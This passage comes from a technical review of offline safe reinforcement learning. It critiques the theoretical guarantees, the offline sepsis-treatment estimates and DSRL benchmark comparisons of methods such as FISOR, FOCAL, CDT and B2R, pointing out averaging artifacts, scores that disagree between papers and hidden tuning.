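where $N$ is the number of records, $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of state and action variables, $h$ is the width over which the estimate averages nearby records, and $\zeta$ describes how smooth the true distribution is. The experiments had 13 state variables and two action variables, so the exponent on $h$ is 28. With $h = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, reducing the second term to 0.1 takes about 80 billion records. The dataset had fewer than 400,000.

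The supporting result about the guardian also has errors. The theorem gives its failure probability as $\exp(-2N^2(\alpha_c-\alpha))$, where $\alpha_c$ is the share of records left outside the region and $\alpha$ is a smaller reference share, but the formula derived in the proof is $\exp(-2N(\alpha_c-\alpha)^2)$. For a difference of 0.01 and a 5% failure probability, the first formula requires 13 records and the second about 15,000. Another step in the proof is that one set lies inside another because its volume is no larger, which does not follow in general. The experiments use a simpler density estimate instead of this classifier, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

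### The sepsis results

Yan and colleagues trained OGSRL on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, which Satija and colleagues had also used. Every four hours, the policy chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was higher for patients with less organ failure, and the safety costs applied to low blood oxygen and low urine output.

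Yan and colleagues report an estimated mortality of 1.4% under the policy, 78% lower than the 6.3% under the clinicians' treatment. They also report a 51% higher reward. The number of states with low oxygen fell by about 50%, and the number with low urine output fell by about 20%.

No patient received treatment from the policy, so these figures are offline estimates. The mortality estimate is the share of simulated patients who died in a model that predicts each next state from similar past cases. Yan and colleagues used the same kind of model to train the policy, so training could have favoured actions that look good only because of errors the evaluation shares. The reported standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points covers only variation between five runs with different random seeds, not errors in the model. An importance-weighted test on held-out patients would have been more independent,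 but its bound would probably have been very wide over 20 decisions.

### What every guarantee assumes

Testing a policy on old data requires correctly recorded costs and episodes that represent the people or situations the policy will meet and are independent of its training. Importance weights also require the probabilities with which the earlier policy chose its actions. When doctors made the earlier decisions, an analyst has to estimate these probabilities, and the estimates are wrong if the doctors used information that the records lack. For example, if doctors gave a strong drug mainly to patients who looked resilient, the drug would appear safer than it is for everyone else, and more records of the same kind would not correct the error. Satija and colleagues warn that such hidden influences can bias models of sepsis treatment.

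Model-based guarantees also require the recorded state to contain everything relevant to the next state. Importance sampling over whole episodes doesn't need this condition if the action probabilities are known. Haroon and Fleming's data certificate makes the fewest assumptions, requiring only a random draw and correct labels. It describes a fixed collection of trajectories, so it can't establish how a policy will behave.

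All guarantees about a policy's future cost assume that the environment stays the same. In the overtaking example, the candidate's estimated cost was 5% because 8% of overtaking episodes ended in a collision. If heavier traffic raised that share to 20%, the cost would rise to 11%, over the limit, and the old test data would not show it. The policy itself can cause such a change, for instance if other drivers react to a car that overtakes more often. Satija and colleagues explicitly exclude changing environments. A user who expects change has to monitor costs after deployment and repeat the test with new data.

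## How much reward do these methods give up for safety?

In a recent comparison on the standard benchmark, only FISOR and FOCAL kept average cost within a strict limit on every task. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest recorded returns, FOCAL's average reward was 0.02 to 0.18 lower than that of plain imitation of the data, depending on the type of task. Most other methods broke the limit often, and one met it only when it earned almost no reward. But papers sometimes report very different scores for the same method, and the benchmark measures only average cost.

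### The DSRL benchmark

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the benchmark, known as DSRL. It has 38 simulated tasks in three families:

- **Safety-Gymnasium** (21 tasks). In 16 of them, a simple robot or car navigates among hazards, for example to reach a goal or press a button. In the other five, a walking, hopping or swimming robot has a speed limit.
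- **Bullet-Safety-Gym** (8 tasks). A ball, car, drone or four-legged robot moves forward or in a circle, and has a cost for leaving a safe area or, in some tasks, for moving too fast.
- **MetaDrive** (9 tasks). A car drives to a destination without hitting other vehicles or leaving the road. The tasks combine three levels of road difficulty with three levels of traffic.

Liu and colleagues created the data by training online safe reinforcement learning algorithms under various cost limits and recording over 75,000 trajectories. They then thinned out trajectories with similar reward and cost, so the datasets range from very cautious to reckless behaviour.

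The benchmark puts reward and cost on common scales:

$$R = \frac{R_\pi - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}, \qquad C = \frac{C_\pi}{\kappa},$$

where $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average reward and cost per episode, $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest recorded returns, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. A policy counts as safe if $C$ is at most 1. The highest recorded return may come from a trajectory that broke the limit, so a safe policy may be unable to reach a reward of 1. The benchmark doesn't state the best safe return, which means we can only measure lost reward against other methods.

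The original protocol trains each method three times under each of three cost limits, runs every policy for 20 episodes, and averages the normalised scores. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the limits as 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two families. Keswani and colleagues instead use a single limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the others.

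Averaging a policy's scores over several cost limits can hide a violation of one of them. For example, a policy with a cost of 15 scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 against limits of 10, 20 and 40. It violates the first limit but counts as safe because its average, 0.875, is below 1. On one driving task, the method of Su and colleagues scored 0.26, 1.08 and 0.81 under the three limits. It exceeded the middle limit, but the main results list it as safe with an average of 0.70.

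### Scores under one strict limit

The next table gives average normalised reward and cost from Keswani and colleagues, who tested 26 of the 38 tasks with three training runs each. We counted the tasks in the last column from the scores for individual tasks. LSPC, by Koirala and colleagues, uses a conditional variational autoencoder, as FOCAL does, but extracts the policy by advantage-weighted regression.

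| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (reward / cost) | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0 of 26 |
| CPQ | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 12 of 26 |
| COptiDICE | 0.32 / 6.96 | 0.55 / 7.64 | 0.63 / 10.26 | 2 of 26 |
| LSPC | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 1.22 | 15 of 26 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 26 of 26 |
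| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 | 26 of 26 |

FOCAL reduced cost to between a fifth and a sixtieth of imitation's, and gave up 0.02, 0.18 and 0.05 in reward relative to imitation in the three families. Imitation is a weak standard because it isn't trained to maximise reward. Compared with the highest average reward of any tested method, safe or not, in each family, FOCAL gave up 0.14, 0.18 and 0.28.

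CPQ met the cost limit on 12 tasks but earned zero or negative reward on all of them. On MetaDrive it was safe because it hardly drove, but on one button-pressing task its cost was 40 times the limit. Liu and colleagues had already seen CPQ swing between these extremes, which they attribute to cost critics that underestimate cost on some tasks and overestimate it on others.

On MetaDrive, COptiDICE earned the highest average reward in the comparison, but its cost was ten times the permitted limit. On CarRun, a Bullet-Safety-Gym task, it had zero cost and a reward of 0.92, the highest of any safe method.

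### What the averages hide

LSPC's average cost on Safety-Gymnasium is over the limit, but all its violations came from the four navigation tasks, where its cost averaged 2.2. It met the limit on all five speed-limit tasks, with an average reward of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for FOCAL and 0.49 for FISOR. Someone who needs a speed-limited walking robot might therefore prefer LSPC despite its overall average cost.

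FOCAL's lead over FISOR is also uneven. On Safety-Gymnasium, more than half of it comes from the hopping robot, where FOCAL scored 0.83 and FISOR 0.14. On MetaDrive, FISOR earned more reward on six of the nine tasks, and on five of those six it also had a lower cost. FOCAL nearly matched FISOR's average reward because of two tasks with medium roads. On one of them, FOCAL's reward was 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.34 across the three runs.

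On the two button-pressing tasks, both methods were safe and had rewards within 0.02 of zero. Every method that earned a reward above 0.01 on these tasks had a safety cost at least four times the limit. The tasks count as successes in the last column of the table, even though no method was both safe and useful on them.

The scores are also averages over training runs, whereas a user deploys the policy from a single run. The highest of three numbers is always at least 0.58 standard deviations above their mean, so the published means and standard deviations imply that on four of the 26 tasks, at least one of FOCAL's three runs exceeded the limit. The same is true of FISOR on two tasks. The clearest case is FOCAL on CarGoal2, a navigation task, where its cost was 0.65 ± 1.10. Since costs cannot be negative, one run must have had a cost of about 1.9, almost twice the limit, and the other two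 must have been near zero.

### Sequence models without value functions

Except for imitation, all the methods in the table learn critics or similar functions from bootstrapped equations, and errors in these functions cause much of the methods' difficulty. Another approach predicts actions directly from recorded sequences. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), published in 2023 by several of the researchers behind DSRL, does this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. At each step, the network receives the recent states and actions, along with the reward and cost still to come, and learns to predict the recorded action. To run the policy, the user sets targets for total reward and total cost, and the program subtracts what the policy receives along the way.

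Without a critic, overestimated values cannot spread to earlier states. But the network has to respond correctly to its reward and cost targets, and the user may request a combination that no recorded trajectory achieved. In the original tests by Liu and colleagues, CDT had the best balance of reward and cost, though its average cost was slightly over the limit on Safety-Gymnasium (1.01) and Bullet-Safety-Gym (1.08). Under the stricter limits of Keswani and colleagues, CDT was safe on only 10 of 26 tasks.

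Su and colleagues argue that CDT treats a cost limit as a target. In its training data, a label of 10 at the start of a trajectory means that the trajectory's total cost was exactly 10. A user who enters a limit of 10 is therefore asking for behaviour that only just stays within the limit, and the data may contain few such trajectories. Setting a lower target doesn't reliably help. When Su and colleagues set the target to 70% of the limit, CDT's cost fell from 0.90 to 0.61 on one task but only from 1.92 to 1.85 on another.

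Their own method, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), changes the data instead. The "region" in its name is the set of recorded trajectories that meet the limit, so it is neither a feasible region nor an uncertainty region. The method has four steps:

1. Discard every trajectory $\tau$ whose total cost $C(\tau)$ exceeds the limit $\kappa$.
2. Raise all the cost labels of each remaining trajectory by its unused budget. If $\hat C_t$ is the cost still to come at step $t$, the new label is $\hat C'_t = \hat C_t + \kappa - C(\tau)$.
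3. Train a transformer to imitate these trajectories, given the new labels.
4. Run the policy with a starting label of $\kappa$ and subtract each cost as it occurs.

Suppose the limit is 10 and a trajectory has a total cost of 4. Its labels originally fall from 4 to 0, and after step 2 they fall from 10 to 6. For a trajectory with a total cost of 9, the new labels fall from 10 to 1. Each label now gives the remaining budget, so the network can learn from all safe trajectories at the same starting label.

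Under the original protocol with three limits, B2R met the safety criterion on 35 of 38 tasks, and CDT met it on 21. The table shows the average scores.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (reward / cost) | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| B2R | 0.42 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.62 |

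B2R gave up some of CDT's reward in the first two families and earned much more on MetaDrive. It also scored well above plain imitation of safe trajectories, so filtering alone doesn't explain its scores. Removing the relabelling step raised the cost on nearly all of the nine tasks tested and left the reward about the same.

B2R failed on AntCircle and on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CarCircle1 and CarCircle2. Su and colleagues blame the datasets, in which high rewards come with high costs. FOCAL met a stricter limit on AntCircle, but Keswani and colleagues did not test it on CarCircle1 or CarCircle2, so its 26 out of 26 is not directly comparable with B2R's 35 out of 38.

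In random environments, filtering by total cost can't separate careful behaviour from luck. Suppose a risky way of driving has a cost of 50 in a quarter of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its expected cost of 12.5 exceeds a limit of 10, but three quarters of its trajectories pass the filter. A policy that imitates those trajectories drives the same way, so its expected cost is also 12.5. B2R's safety theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the policy's predicted cost is below the limit by a margin of $\delta/2$ and that the predictions are accurate. Those assumptions are most of what a user would want to establish. The theorem also states a limit of $\kappa$, but its proof shows only that the cost is likely to stay below $\kappa + \delta/2$.

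Su and colleagues also tested B2R on six tasks with the strict limits, which allows a rough comparison with FISOR and FOCAL.

| Task | B2R (reward / cost) | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.60 / 0.98 | 0.34 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.00 |
| DroneCircle | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.00 |
| AntVelocity | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 0.00 |
| Easy road, light traffic | 0.60 / 0.00 | 0.38 / 0.53 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
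| Medium road, medium traffic | 0.74 / 0.08 | 0.39 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.94 |
| Hard road, dense traffic | 0.42 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.34 | 0.30 / 0.59 |

On the three driving tasks, B2R got higher reward and lower cost than FOCAL. On the last two, it also matched the reward of COptiDICE (0.73 and 0.42), whose cost was about eight times the limit. So FISOR and FOCAL give up more reward on MetaDrive than safety requires. B2R's advantage is less clear on the robot tasks, because two of its costs were only just under the limit and both other methods had zero cost.

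### Different scores for the same method

The FISOR scores in this last table agree to two decimals between the two papers on all six tasks. Independent training runs would almost never match that closely, so both papers probably took the numbers from the same source. The two papers often disagree elsewhere, and the tasks below are some of those with large differences.

| Method and task | Su and colleagues, three limits (reward / cost) | Keswani and colleagues, one strict limit |
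|---|---|---|
| Imitation, swimming robot | 0.49 / 4.72 | 0.38 / 2.98 |
| CPQ, BallRun | 0.22 / 1.27 | 0.85 / 13.67 |
| CDT, medium road and traffic | 0.45 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 2.13 |
| LSPC, CarRun | 0.97 / 0.13 | 0.97 / 2.06 |
| FISOR, DroneRun | 0.44 / 2.52 | 0.30 / 0.55 |

The cost limits explain part of this. If a policy ignores the limit, its normalised cost is $C_\pi/5$ with a limit of 5, but only about $C_\pi/17$ when averaged over limits of 10, 20 and 40. The stricter protocol therefore multiplies the policy's normalised cost by 3.4, and the factor is the same for Safety-Gymnasium.

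Imitation of all the data takes no cost limit, so its scores can be used to check whether the two papers differ only in their limits. If they did, the scores would differ by a factor of 3.4 on every task. On the 26 shared tasks, the factor ranges from 0.5 to 5.7, with a median of about 2.5. For the swimming robot, the scores correspond to costs of about 160 and 30 per episode. Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain that gap, since the standard deviation across the three runs in the second paper was only 0.07. The network settings, the length of training or the software probably differed.

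FISOR's scores on DroneRun differ even more. FISOR doesn't take a cost limit either, so its two scores correspond to about 43 and 3 units of cost per episode. The higher cost comes from the paper with the looser limits, so the limits can't explain the difference. CPQ's difference on BallRun is also hard to attribute to limits, because a stricter limit should not raise the reward from 0.22 to 0.85.

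In other cases, results vary more between training runs. LSPC's cost of 2.06 on CarRun has a standard deviation of 1.04, and CDT's cost on AntCircle was 7.44 ± 4.33. Su and colleagues also report two results for CDT on the driving task with medium road and traffic, in separate tables but under the same three limits. The first is a reward of 0.45 and a cost of 0.75, which is safe and matches the original benchmark. The second, from the test of lower cost targets, is a reward of 0.81 and a cost of 1.92, which is unsafe.

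Tuning may also put older methods at a disadvantage. Keswani and colleagues developed FOCAL for the protocol they report, but they ran CPQ, COptiDICE and CDT with settings from the benchmark's software library, and LSPC with the settings its developers, Koirala and colleagues, reported for DSRL. Koirala and colleagues evaluated LSPC under three limits, so their settings may not suit a single, stricter limit.

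### Average cost and safety in every state

FISOR and FOCAL are designed to avoid every violation wherever possible, but the benchmark measures only average cost. Keswani and colleagues state that their results don't measure state-wise safety. If each violating step costs 1, a limit of 10 allows an average of ten violations per episode. FOCAL's cost on CarGoal1 is 0.80 of the limit, or about eight violations per episode, which still counts as safe.

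A policy can incur a cost above zero without making a mistake, because an episode may start outside the feasible region. To test state-wise safety, researchers would need to know the true feasible region, start episodes throughout it, and count every violation as a failure.

FOCAL had no safety violations on ten of the 26 tasks. This is stronger evidence, but each policy ran for only 20 episodes, so even for a policy with no violations, the 95% upper bound on its chance of a violation per episode is 14%. Violations did occur on CarCircle, one of the ten tasks, in the separate test of the hazard critic.

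Rare but severe episodes also make average cost hard to estimate. Suppose a policy has a cost of 300 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its expected cost is 15, which is over a limit of 10, but there is a 36% chance that 20 test episodes include none of the costly ones.

### Settings chosen by running the policy

Researchers often choose an offline method's settings by running policies in the simulator, as with 1R2R. Keswani and colleagues chose 16 candidate actions for FOCAL after testing 1 to 64 on five tasks. The average reward was 0.54 with 16 candidates, 0.51 with 64 and 0.44 with one. The main results include the scores used to make this choice. This probably has a limited effect on the results, because FOCAL uses the same settings on all tasks and the other 21 tasks weren't part of the test. Still, a hospital couldn't choose settings this way without trying the policies on patients.

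B2R's listed settings include stopping training early when reward stagnates. B2R has no critic to estimate reward from the data, so detecting this presumably requires running the policy during training.

Choosing settings by their test results also reintroduces the optimizer's curse, so the chosen setting tends to give up more reward than the tests show. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes would remove this bias, but the selection still would not be offline, because it required running all the candidate policies.

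The datasets are also unusually favourable. They come from algorithms trained to meet various cost limits, so most contain both good safe behaviour and many violations, whereas a company's records might contain only one way of working. *FAWAC* (2024) describes a harder test that removes 90% of the trajectories with a cost between 0 and 30 and sets the limit at 20, leaving little safe behaviour to learn from. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers only three simulated environments, and call for more diverse datasets, ideally from the real world.
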